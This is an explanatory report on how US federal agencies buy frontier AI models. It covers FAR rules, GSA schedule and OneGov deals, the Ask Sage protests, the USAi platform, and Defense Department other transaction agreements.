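# How the US government buys frontier AI: contract vehicles, prices and government-wide deals

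## How the US government buys technology, and what is different about AI

US government agencies buy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models sold by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, under much the same law that governs their purchases of laptops and legal advice. They do much of this buying through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA keeps a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, called the GSA schedule, and since April 2025 it has negotiated government-wide prices and terms under a program called OneGov. The Defense Department also uses other transaction agreements (OTAs), which Congress lets certain agencies sign mostly outside the ordinary purchasing rules. In August 2025 developers began offering models to agencies for a dollar or less. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic switched to charging discounted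 rates based on how much text a model processes, while some competitors kept offers under a dollar.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants software that 2,000 employees can use to summarize case files. Congress first passes an appropriation, which grants money for a stated purpose and period, often one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and sets management policy, then releases the money to the agency in portions. The Antideficiency Act prohibits the agency from committing more money than it has.

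Next, the benefits office writes down what it needs, which federal buyers call the requirement. Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to commit the government to a contract, can make the purchase. The contracting officer researches the market, plans the purchase and usually issues a solicitation, a document that invites sellers to make offers.

The main rulebook for federal purchasing is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which agencies extend with their own supplements. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14275, *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement* (2025), put the FAR's length at more than 2,000 pages and the spending it governs at nearly $1 trillion a year. Agencies must also follow procurement statutes, which a rewrite of the FAR cannot remove. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to seek full and open competition,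 in which any responsible seller may make an offer, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include extreme urgency and products that only one company can supply, and the contracting officer generally has to justify their use in writing. Congress also treats GSA's schedule program as competitive if the program stays open to all responsible sellers and orders lead to the lowest overall cost of meeting the need. An agency using the schedule program can therefore satisfy the duty to compete without running a competition open to the whole market.

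A second statute, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, requires agencies to prefer commercial products and services, broadly those that companies sell or offer to the general public. Part 12 of the FAR sets out shorter procedures for buying them. A chatbot subscription will usually qualify as commercial, but a model that a contractor trains from scratch on an agency's secret data probably will not.

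Before the award, the contracting officer must find the price fair and reasonable. The usual evidence is competing offers, published price lists and what other customers pay. The law exempts sellers of commercial products from providing certified data on their costs, so the market is the main check on the price. A losing bidder may protest to the agency, a federal court or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. In June 2026 the officials rewriting the FAR proposed a 35-day target for agencies to decide protests filed with them, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

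The benefits office may not need a new contract if it can order through an existing contract vehicle. A contract binds a seller to deliver and the government to pay. A contract vehicle is a standing agreement that fixes who may sell and on what terms, but commits agencies to buying little or nothing. An order is the actual purchase under a vehicle, with a quantity, a period and a price. The order normally creates the obligation, which is money the government has legally committed. An announced amount may therefore be much larger than the amount obligated. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave four AI companies OTAs with ceilings of $200 million each. A ceiling is the most an agreement may pay out, so the department could spend far less.

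After placing the order, the agency checks that the product works, and a responsible official authorizes its use on government systems. The contracting officer then oversees performance. Many federal contracts run for a base year with option years that the government can use or decline, so the agency regularly decides whether to renew, hold a new competition or stop. GAO can audit the purchase at any point and report to Congress, but it does not approve purchases in advance.

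### Tokens, seats and versions

Sellers of AI mainly charge by the seat or by the token. A seat is a license for one person for a month or a year, and its price doesn't depend on how much that person uses the model. Under token-based pricing, buyers pay for what they use. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Developers usually set one price per million tokens that a model reads and a higher price per million that it writes.

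Some invented prices show how usage affects token and seat bills differently. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a 20,000-word case file (about 27,000 tokens) and its 500-word summary (about 700) cost about nine cents together. If each of the 2,000 employees summarizes ten files a day for 250 working days, the office pays about $450,000 a year. Seats for all of them at $20 a month would cost a similar amount, $480,000. If only a quarter of the staff use the tool, the token bill drops to just over $110,000, while the seat bill stays at $480,000. But if all the staff use it and the model processes every file five times to check its summaries, the token bill passes $2 million.

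A model version is one trained release. Developers release new versions under an existing product name, withdraw old ones and often charge different prices for large and small versions of the same generation. So an order for "access to" a company's models may deliver something quite different in its last month than in its first.

### Why AI fits the system badly

The most obvious problem is timing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. GAO chose the 13 purchases for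 variety, and they include facial matching and image analysis as well as chatbots, so the two-year figure reflects officials' experience and is not an average for frontier models. Still, officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed complained that traditional time frames suit AI poorly.

Buying through an existing contract vehicle is faster than awarding a new contract, but the agency gives up some control. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Its officials told GAO that a new contract would have missed their deadlines, so they used an existing one, whose terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after award. This tradeoff recurs throughout federal AI buying. Agencies save time by accepting terms that someone else set earlier, often for a different product.

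Testing would be hard even with ideal contract terms. An agency normally uses a frontier model by sending text to the developer's or a cloud company's computers and getting text back. It can't inspect the model's internal parameters or training data the way it could inspect a truck's engine. It can test the model's answers, but it can't test every possible question, and good results on one version may not hold for the next. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. For USAi, its platform offering agencies several companies' chat models, GSA has repeatedly run the same set of tests, partly to see whether new versions justify prices that are often much higher.

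The remaining difficulty is estimating cost. A contracting officer can budget for laptops by multiplying the price by the number of employees, but the cost of tokens depends on how much employees will use AI, which is hard to know before they have formed habits. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which is building AI infrastructure for the service, also told GAO that buyers often overlook the computing needed to keep a system running. GSA officials chose to pursue usage pricing for USAi because they expected most employees to use it lightly. That is sensible for occasional chat but looks riskier for software agents, which can read and write a great deal of text unattended.

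AI also makes it harder to judge whether a price is reasonable. If several developers each offer a model for a dollar, the contracting officer has plenty of evidence that a dollar is the going rate, but almost none about what the same service will cost at renewal.

### The push towards GSA and commercial products

Orders President Trump signed in March and April 2025 changed which purchases are easy for agencies to make. In Executive Order 14240, *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement*, he gave agencies 60 days to propose having GSA buy common goods and services for them. He also told OMB to put GSA in charge of government-wide contracts for information technology, though GSA may defer or decline the role when necessary to avoid interrupting service.

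Agencies spent $488.9 billion on common goods and services in fiscal year 2024, including $82.1 billion on information technology, and less than a fifth of the total went through GSA (Vought 2025). The FAR then encouraged agencies to look at existing government-wide contracts before creating new ones. In *Consolidating Federal Procurement Activities*, the memorandum known as M-25-31, OMB's director, Russell Vought, announced that the FAR would instead require agencies to use an existing contract that meets their needs with a commercial product, unless the head of the agency grants an exception. GAO later described the resulting text more loosely, as a general requirement to use schedules and government-wide contracts "under certain circumstances".

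Vought wanted to centralize some purchases but not all, giving priority to needs that are simple, standard and the same in every agency over those that are complex or tied to an agency's mission. A general writing assistant is close to the first kind. A system that helps decide benefit claims is much closer to the second, even if it uses the same model, and M-25-31 gives a good reason for the benefits agency to buy that system itself.

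Executive Order 14271, *Ensuring Commercial, Cost-Effective Solutions in Federal Contracts*, pushed agencies to buy commercial products. A contracting officer who wants something non-commercial must now explain why, with market research and price analysis, and the agency's senior procurement executive must approve or deny the request in writing. The preference for commercial products was three decades old, but agencies had not acted on it very thoroughly. Vought (2026), in *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services*, reported that more than two-thirds of contract spending in fiscal year 2024 still went on non-commercial products and services. He required agencies to account for each recent non-commercial award above $10 million.

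For frontier AI, the two policies favor the same kind of purchase, an order for a standard model through GSA. The models are commercial, developers sell them with little or no customization, and nearly every agency wants them, so an agency has the least to explain when it buys this way.

### Where the FAR rewrite stands

Executive Order 14275 called for cutting the FAR down to provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound buying. Vought (2025), in *Overhauling the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, counted nearly 3,000 directives in the old text. Formally changing a regulation requires a published proposal and a public comment period, so the FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the FAR, first took a shortcut by posting model text online, part by part. Agencies had 30 days to adopt each part as a "deviation", an authorized departure from the regulation. The National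 Law Review notes that the Council did not publish these models in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules. The new Part 12 on commercial buying appeared on August 14, 2025, according to the Department of Commerce (2025). GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Pushes Biggest Federal Acquisition Reform in 50 Years* reports that OMB cut roughly 500 pages overall.

Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, fourteen months after the order. OMB (2026) called the proposals the first of three packages. One proposal would replace a five-page regulation on written acquisition plans with a one-page tip sheet and permit oral plans where appropriate. This would save time but may leave auditors fewer written records to review. The second package followed on September 18. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, counted eight of twelve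 planned rules under way, with comments on the second package due by October 19 and no date for final rules. By early December 2026, neither the remaining proposals nor any final rule appeared to have been published.

The delay has limited practical effect because virtually all agencies have adopted the model text and many already write it into solicitations and contracts. In one September proposal that bears directly on AI, the Council would move the procedures for ordering from GSA schedules out of the FAR and into GSA's own regulation. GSA proposed a matching rule on September 22. If both become final, GSA, which runs the government's main catalog, will also write the rules for ordering from it.

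### Routes to a frontier model

An agency can get access to the same model in several ways, and the rules that apply depend on which it chooses. In every case, the agency needs an appropriation available for the purpose, and a cloud service that handles federal data generally needs authorization under FedRAMP, the government-wide security program for cloud services.

| Route | How the agency gets the model | Main buying rules |
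|---|---|---|
| Schedule order | Orders from a developer or reseller in GSA's catalog | FAR and GSA ordering procedures; competition among schedule sellers, or a written reason for limiting it |
| OneGov offer | Orders at prices and terms that GSA negotiated for all agencies, usually through a schedule contract | Those of the underlying contract, plus the offer's own conditions and end date |
| OTA | Signs an agreement for research, a prototype or follow-on production, if Congress has given it the power | The authorizing statute; mostly outside the FAR; for Defense Department prototypes, competition as far as practicable |
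| Cloud marketplace | Uses a model that its cloud supplier hosts or resells | Those of the existing cloud contract, whose scope must cover the model |
| Custom contract | Awards a new contract for work built to its own needs | FAR; full and open competition or a written exception; senior written approval if the product is non-commercial |

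## GSA schedule contracts and how a OneGov offer works

GSA negotiates a OneGov offer with a developer. OneGov has no contract of its own, so an agency that wants the offer usually places an ordinary order under a schedule contract that a reseller already holds. GSA now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. On its *Buy SI* page, last updated on November 25, 2026, the instruction for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok is "Contact reseller". Of the five developers listed there, only Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, sells its product on GSA Advantage, the government's shopping website.

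### From price list to order

Resellers sell other companies' products at prices and on terms that GSA has approved. Carahsoft Technology, one of the largest, has held its schedule contract since 2018. The contract covers products from more than 300 companies, according to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a decision on a protest against the ChatGPT offer. Some of these companies find the requirements for selling directly to the government burdensome, and smaller ones often can't afford the necessary staff and systems. Others are happy to leave part of the risk with the reseller, according to Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov Strategy* (2025).

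A product joins a reseller's price list through a modification, a written change to a contract already in force. GSA added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's contract this way in June 2024, and any agency could order it from then on. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, was listed at $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. The listing drew little notice, and on August 5, 2025 GSA announced ChatGPT as a new addition to the schedule, along with Claude and Gemini.

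The OneGov offer came a day later. GSA (2025) said that each participating agency would pay $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, with training materials and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. GSA put the offer into effect by modifying Carahsoft's contract again to change the listed price. The modification that added ChatGPT was number PS-0710, and the one that repriced it was PS-1153. If GSA numbers them in sequence, it changed this contract more than 400 times in the 14 months between the two, or about once a day. Claude went through the same steps much faster, joining the list in July 2025 and dropping to $1 in August.

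The last step is for the agency to place an order. The Department of Health and Human Services was the first to take the $1 offer, according to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. Felipe Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, told FedScoop that Carahsoft supplied the contract vehicle and some support, while OpenAI trained the department's staff. A reseller executive called a OneGov offer "like any other line item" on the schedule, and thought all the press releases had confused agencies about something simple.

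The $1 price also made the order easier to place. The FAR's *Ordering procedures for supplies, and services not requiring a statement of work* (2026) allows an agency to place an order with any schedule seller if it costs no more than the micro-purchase threshold, which was $10,000 for most purchases in August 2025. A department with 80,000 employees could take ChatGPT for $1 without comparing it with anything else. At the old price, the order would have cost about $15 million, and the contracting officer would have had to seek competing quotes or justify in writing a decision not to. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, agencies that expect heavy use must again do one or the other.

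An agency that expects to order repeatedly can set up a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement under a schedule contract. Under the FAR rewrite, its buying office no longer needs the agency head's approval to give a single company an agreement worth more than $100 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*.

### What OneGov adds to the schedule

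GSA launched OneGov in April 2025, starting with information technology. It promised the companies that make software or hardware, which it calls manufacturers, a more direct way to deal with the government. It also cited two agreements it had already reached, one with Microsoft and one that temporarily cut the price of Google Workspace by 71%.

Federal News Network found that GSA launched its "OneGov Strategy" with a press release and a blog post while it was still writing the strategy itself. The outlet counted this as probably the third attempt in 25 years to buy software for the whole government at once, after a program called SmartBuy and the Defense Department's enterprise software initiative, both of which had limited success. An industry source doubted that agencies would be disciplined enough to use the shared licenses. Still, the software market suits central negotiation fairly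 well, since ten vendors accounted for 73% of the licenses that 24 agencies bought, according to a January 2024 GAO finding cited by Federal News Network.

By the end of 2025, GSA had signed 19 agreements and set out a process for signing more. According to its *End of Year OneGov Update*, GSA was focusing on software and cloud companies with more than $500 million a year in federal sales, customers in all 24 of the largest agencies, and cloud products with FedRAMP authorization. Three lower tiers covered smaller companies, down to those with $10 million in sales and customers in five agencies. Companies below that threshold had to wait for GSA to set a timeline.

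To take part, a company submits a limited-time offer listing its products and proposed discounts. GSA wants the offer to be open to every agency, to match or beat all of the company's existing discounts and to last at least until September 30, 2027. It also prefers to deal with the company directly. GSA published these criteria after its first AI deals, which would not have met several of them. OpenAI's $1 offer lasted a year and went through Carahsoft, and ChatGPT Enterprise did not receive FedRAMP authorization until early 2026. So the tiers are a better description of how GSA treats established software companies than of how it chose frontier developers.

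Warren Blankenship, a director in GSA's purchasing arm, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA to Extend OneGov Software Deals in Next Phases* that the limited-time offers were meant to lead to more permanent, direct contracts, and that the next phase would extend some of the offers. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, thought GSA had used the agreements mainly "to focus attention" on options it would like agencies to consider, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026).

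GSA has made slow progress towards contracting directly with manufacturers. In June 2025 Lawrence Hale, who runs GSA's technology buying, said it was trying to "flip" the relationship between manufacturers and resellers. In December he told FedScoop that manufacturers "don't have the capabilities to do the roles that resellers did", and that it takes time to get a large manufacturer its own schedule contract. Perplexity signed a direct deal in November 2025, which GSA (2025) called the first of its kind for a frontier AI platform. A year later none of the other four developers on GSA's page had done the same. Carahsoft and other resellers have lost much less business than GSA first suggested they would.

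### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI to agencies, was on the same Carahsoft contract as OpenAI and Anthropic. On August 15, 2025, nine days after the ChatGPT announcement, it filed two protests with GAO, one against OpenAI's $1 offer and one against Anthropic's. It filed a third about a week later against Google's 47-cent offer, as Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* reported.

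The company argued that the offers broke the rules on pricing commercial products because nobody sells an unlimited annual license for $1 in the commercial market. It also argued that GSA had bypassed the requirements for competition. Finally, it said the offers would create lock-in, because agencies would come to depend on the nearly free products and rivals would have no fair chance when the offers ended.

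Ask Sage said the products lacked FedRAMP authorization and did not meet the rules for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. In its protest against Anthropic's offer, Ask Sage also said that Claude did not comply with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for military technology. It said the deals were inconsistent with GSA's own OneGov strategy and asked for the immediate termination of the parts of Carahsoft's contract that contained the $1 licenses.

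Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive, told Washington Technology that the offers "can't be used in any meaningful way". If so, lock-in is less of a concern, since an agency is unlikely to become dependent on a product it can't use. But the security objection was always likely to weaken as the developers obtained authorizations, which would make lock-in a more serious concern.

GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests on December 18, 2025 (B-423826 and B-423827), without considering whether any of these complaints was right. The Competition in Contracting Act lets GAO hear protests about solicitations and contract awards. GAO generally treats changes to an awarded contract as contract administration, a matter for the government and the contractor. Ask Sage had conceded that it wanted to undo a modification, so the protests fell outside GAO's authority.

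After GSA asked for dismissal, Ask Sage also argued that the modification had materially expanded the scope of Carahsoft's contract. GAO makes an exception for such cases because an agency that uses a modification to add work the original contract didn't cover is in effect buying something new without the competition that the law requires. But the exception is open only to an "interested party", meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. Ask Sage was a supplier to Carahsoft and had never bid for Carahsoft's contract.

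Ask Sage replied that it competed with OpenAI in the same sales channel. GAO accepted that the company might lose sales, but held that a supplier's losses are not direct enough to count. GAO's decision on the Anthropic offer, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), applies the same reasoning in nearly the same words.

In Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, Chaillan accused the government of avoiding competition through "exploitative loopholes". GAO was following its own precedents, so "loophole" is a little unfair. But the result is odd, because selling through a reseller, as most frontier developers do, spares a company the cost of dealing directly with the government but leaves it almost no way to protest when GSA reprices a competitor's product on the same contract.

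### Who can still bring a challenge

A rival reseller, or a developer with its own schedule contract, might have a better claim to be an interested party, but it would still have to show that the change went beyond the scope of Carahsoft's contract. That would be hard to show in the case of ChatGPT, which had been on the price list for over a year when GSA changed the price. A protest might be stronger if GSA had added and discounted a product in a single modification.

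Competitors can challenge an agency's order more easily than the price list. GAO hears protests about orders under schedule contracts, and a schedule seller that wanted to compete for an order has a direct interest in it. A $1 order leaves almost nothing to protest, because the agency had no duty to compare sellers. A multimillion-dollar order for tokens gives competitors more to challenge, including the agency's reasons for choosing one brand.

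Suppliers cannot bypass GAO by going to the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears protests. Percipient.ai, which sells analytics and AI, tried this in 2023 over an order that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave to CACI, a larger contractor. Percipient, a would-be subcontractor, argued that the agency had ignored the legal preference for commercial products. On August 28, 2025, while the Ask Sage protests were pending, the full Federal Circuit appeals court ruled 7–4 that only actual or prospective bidders may sue (Wiley, *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026. The limit applies whatever law the agency allegedly broke (Jenner & Block, *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai*, 2026).

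Carahsoft could bring a dispute about its own contract, but it has no obvious reason to, since it agreed to the new prices. That leaves auditors, inspectors general and Congress, who can examine a OneGov offer without having lost business to it. But they can't give a competitor the remedy Ask Sage wanted, and they tend to get involved after agencies have started using the product.

### USAi, GSA's shared platform

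USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025, lets agencies try models from several companies without buying and approving each company's models separately. Employees can use a chat assistant to write code or summarize documents, and choose which model answers. Agency programmers can connect their own software to the models through a single interface, and managers can track use through a console. Early demonstrations also included central logging and tests for bias, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025). By April 2026, USAi offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026).

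Whitman described the problem that both USAi and OneGov address as inertia. In MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027*, Whitman said that agencies don't want to buy everyone a license just to try a chatbot whose benefits they can't predict. A shared trial solves this by letting an agency compare models before it places an order. For example, it can give the same 50 case files to three models and see which summaries its staff would accept.

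GSA began USAi as a six-month trial under written agreements with partner agencies. It paid for the trial from the Federal Citizen Services Fund, which gets money from Congress and other agencies. Fifteen agencies were using USAi in April 2026, and others were on a waiting list. By June, more than 25 were using it, and GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026).

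In its budget request that April, GSA had said it would start charging during fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. On September 1, a month before that year began, GSA updated its website to give the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" (Dille, 2026). An agency therefore pays GSA for running the platform and also pays for the tokens its employees use. GSA gave no figures and did not respond when Will (2026) asked for details. In mid-October GSA still said on its *Partnerships* page for USAi that the free trial had ended and that rates would be "announced soon". In late November GSA's buying page still had the September wording, with no amount.

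Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued that USAi is still worth paying for. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free* (Bracken, 2026) reports that he said GSA does the "boring" work of buying, authorizing and testing models, which can take an agency months. Palmer also promised to pass OneGov savings on to users. His argument is plausible, especially for small agencies with few technical staff. To judge whether USAi is good value, an agency would need to compare the platform fee with the cost of ordering one model directly.

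Charging also means that GSA, which negotiates with the developers and tests their models, now needs revenue from agencies that use those models through its platform. No source suggests that this has biased its tests, but an agency that relies on them has a reason to run a few of its own.

A contractor called (US)AI is easy to confuse with the platform. The contractor is a Maryland company that sells a product called the Intelligent Computing Platform. In October 2026 it became the first small business to win a direct OneGov contract, which offers discounts on licenses and pilots until September 30, 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

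### The case for one buyer, and the objections

For decades agencies have negotiated separately for the same software and often paid different prices. Heather Stier, an adviser at GSA, argued at an industry conference that this raises costs, slows modernization and makes risks harder to manage. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called using OneGov a "no-brainer" and asked who would rather have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services. Brian Peltier, the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, cared more about speed and expected agencies to start by asking what they could get quickly from the catalog.

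The argument for negotiating centrally is strong for a general chatbot like ChatGPT, since having 50 legal teams negotiate 50 sets of terms would be wasteful. The AI offers are weaker evidence of GSA's bargaining power, because a developer that badly wants government customers might charge $1 even if GSA were a weak negotiator.

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, thought one set of terms couldn't cover what different agencies need from the same product. Horton wanted a statement of work written for the department's tasks, and direct power over the contractor when the work fell short. Horton feared that with GSA's contracting officers in between, nobody would be clearly responsible for enforcing the terms. Another government AI leader expected poor customer service and calls to "somebody's voicemail".

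GSA and the sellers say this is a misunderstanding of the program. Hale told FedScoop that GSA negotiates prices, terms and accountability in advance and leaves daily support to the developers and their partners. A person involved in vendor talks with GSA said agencies "call us; they don't call GSA" when something breaks.

They are probably right about support. An agency also signs its own order, which its contracting officer can enforce. But Horton's point about terms still holds. If the standard offer doesn't include a right the agency needs, such as a right to test new model versions, someone has to negotiate it separately, and a busy agency may go without it.

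Resellers have objected mostly to GSA's plan to do without them. They handle customization, data migration, training and compliance, and they supply staff with security clearances. Without resellers, a developer would have to do this work itself or pay someone else to do it. GSA has largely accepted this argument. Hale now describes the resellers' role as "more focused" and expects them to stay involved.

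Smaller vendors have been less satisfied. GSA's tiers put the largest suppliers first, and a company that needs revenue from each sale can't match a price of $1 for a whole department. The contract with (US)AI shows that a small business can take part, but it came 18 months after OneGov began.

Central buying also lets one decision affect every agency. On February 27, 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA announced that it was removing the company from USAi and the schedule. GSA's purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, said the OneGov deal was over too, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A federal court paused the president's directive on March 26, and on April 3 GSA (2026) withdrew the removal and restored the earlier arrangements. The directive would still have applied to every agency if each had held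 its own contract with Anthropic, but each would have had to end that contract itself. Because so many agencies relied on GSA, GSA could close their main ways of buying Claude in a day.

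## Other transaction agreements and the Defense Department's frontier AI awards

The Defense Department bypassed GSA when it signed OTAs with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025. An OTA binds both sides but is not legally a procurement contract, so most of the rules for such contracts apply only if the two sides write them into the agreement.

In 1989, Congress gave the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) temporary authority to use other transaction agreements, but only for research. It later made the authority permanent and extended it to the whole department and to prototypes and production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Supporters hoped to attract companies that avoid defense work because of slow awards, disputes over intellectual property and the cost of setting up a special accounting system for the government.

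### What the law allows

Section 4021 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers basic, applied and advanced research, while the frontier AI awards fall under section 4022, which authorizes the Defense Department to carry out certain prototype projects. A prototype can be a proof of concept, a business process or "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A model that anyone can buy may therefore count as a prototype if the department tries it on a new military task. The project must also be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or improving its systems, a requirement that is not hard for a general-purpose model to meet.

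The department must also meet one of four conditions. By far the most common is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project. A project can also qualify if all significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, or if sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. If none of these applies, the senior procurement executive can decide in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OTA.

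A "nontraditional" company is one that, for at least a year, has not worked on any defense contract subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how contractors calculate and assign their costs. Those standards generally exempt commercial sales, so a very large company can sell to the department for years and remain nontraditional. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in OTA obligations over four years.

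Larger agreements need higher approval. The amounts below include all options.

| Agreement | Who approves it | What the official must find | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | The agreement meets one of the four conditions, and an OTA is essential to the project's success | None required |
| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | The same condition, and an OTA is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days before |
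| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A service acquisition executive, one of two under secretaries or one of three agency directors | The prototype met the conditions, and the award is essential to critical national security objectives | At the time of the award |

At DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the director approves large prototypes. Congress lowered the approval levels for prototypes in December 2024. Before then, the senior procurement executive generally had to approve prototypes between $100 million and $500 million, and an under secretary had to approve anything larger. The next year's defense authorization act only corrected a spelling in this section of the law and did not change the thresholds, according to the notes in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the law updated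 in September 2026.

The frontier AI awards had ceilings of $200 million each, so they needed approval only at the lowest of these levels. Section 4022 applies the thresholds to each transaction separately. The four ceilings total $800 million, and a single agreement of that size would have required a month's notice to Congress, but the separate awards did not.

### From prototype to production

The department must use competitive procedures for prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable". If it chose the participants competitively and they successfully complete the prototype, it can give them a production award without another competition. That award can be a second OTA or an ordinary FAR contract. For software, "production" can mean wider use, because the law covers any award to implement a prototype's results "for continued or expanded use".

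The only competition may therefore take place when the purchase still looks small. A company that skips a $2 million pilot might miss its chance at a much larger contract. Since 2022 the department has been able to make a noncompetitive production award even if its original request for proposals never mentioned one. The department also decides whether the prototype succeeded. Section 4022 sets no standard for success and doesn't itself require independent operational testing before production.

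### Commercial solutions openings

A commercial solutions opening describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions, whereas a traditional solicitation describes in detail what the government wants to buy. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, pioneered the method in 2016 and used it to award prototype OTAs.

The process usually has three steps. Companies first send a short written brief or a set of slides. Officials then invite the most promising companies to pitch in person. Finally, the department asks one or more of them for a full proposal and negotiates the price, the work and the terms. An office that wanted help sorting maintenance records could use this process to compare a chatbot, a search tool and a custom model without deciding in advance which kind it needed.

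An opening can also lead to a fixed-price contract under the FAR. Congress made that authority permanent at the end of 2021 and treats the method as competitive, even though officials judge each proposal on its merits and don't have to score rival offers against a common specification. This suits very different proposals, but a losing company has less to compare itself with.

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made OTAs and commercial solutions openings the default for programs on the software acquisition pathway, the department's process for delivering software quickly and in stages. Contracting officers now have to explain why an OTA doesn't suit a software project, whereas previously they had to explain why it did. An executive order in April told the department to prefer OTAs more generally. Congress had already told the department in 2017 to establish a preference for them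 in science, technology and prototyping programs.

### Protections that the department has to negotiate

GAO describes an OTA as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The department's negotiators can copy terms from the FAR, change them or leave them out.

| Subject | Usual position under a FAR contract | Position under an OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the work | The government can terminate on its own, and the contractor generally cannot | The sides negotiate, and some agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent |
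| Costs | Large noncommercial contracts can require certified cost data and compliance with cost accounting standards | The company provides what the agreement requires |
| Audits | Standard clauses give auditors access to records | GAO gets access under agreements with payments above $5 million, with exceptions; other access depends on the agreement |
| Inventions and data | Statutes and standard clauses set the government's starting rights | The sides negotiate ownership and licenses |
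| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act sets a process for claims and appeals | The agreement sets the process |

Under Section 4022, procurement ethics rules still apply to prototype OTAs as they do to ordinary federal purchases, so officials can't leak one bidder's proposal to another.

The requirement to give GAO access doesn't cover a company that had no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year, and the head of the contracting activity can waive it after notifying Congress and GAO. An AI developer with little government business, the kind of company OTAs are meant to attract, might therefore be exempt.

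For a standard chatbot, though, the department gives up less than the table suggests, since FAR contracts for commercial products don't normally include the cost rules either. The lost protections matter more when a developer builds something specifically for the military, because the department then has no market price for judging whether the bill is reasonable.

### Limits on protests

A company passed over for an OTA has fewer ways to challenge the decision than one passed over for a FAR contract. GAO's protest system covers procurement contracts, so GAO generally won't review who won an OTA or why, but it will consider whether the agency had the legal authority to use one.

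Oracle won a protest on that basis in 2018. After a much smaller prototype, the Army had given the cloud company REAN Cloud a production OTA worth up to $950 million, which it later cut to $65 million. GAO found that the prototype agreement did not provide for a production award and that REAN had not finished the prototype. Oracle could protest even though it had not competed for the prototype. Congress has since loosened the rules on follow-on awards, so a rival today would probably have a stronger case arguing that the prototype was unfinished.

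The Court of Federal Claims hears protests "in connection with a procurement", and its judges have disagreed about when an OTA qualifies. In 2019 the court declined to hear a protest by SpaceX, which had lost a competition for Air Force agreements to develop rockets. The Air Force planned to hold a separate competition for the launches, so the court found the connection to a procurement too weak. In 2022 another judge agreed to hear a protest by Hydraulics International over prototype power units for Army aircraft, because the winner could receive a production contract without a new competition. Hydraulics International lost on the merits.

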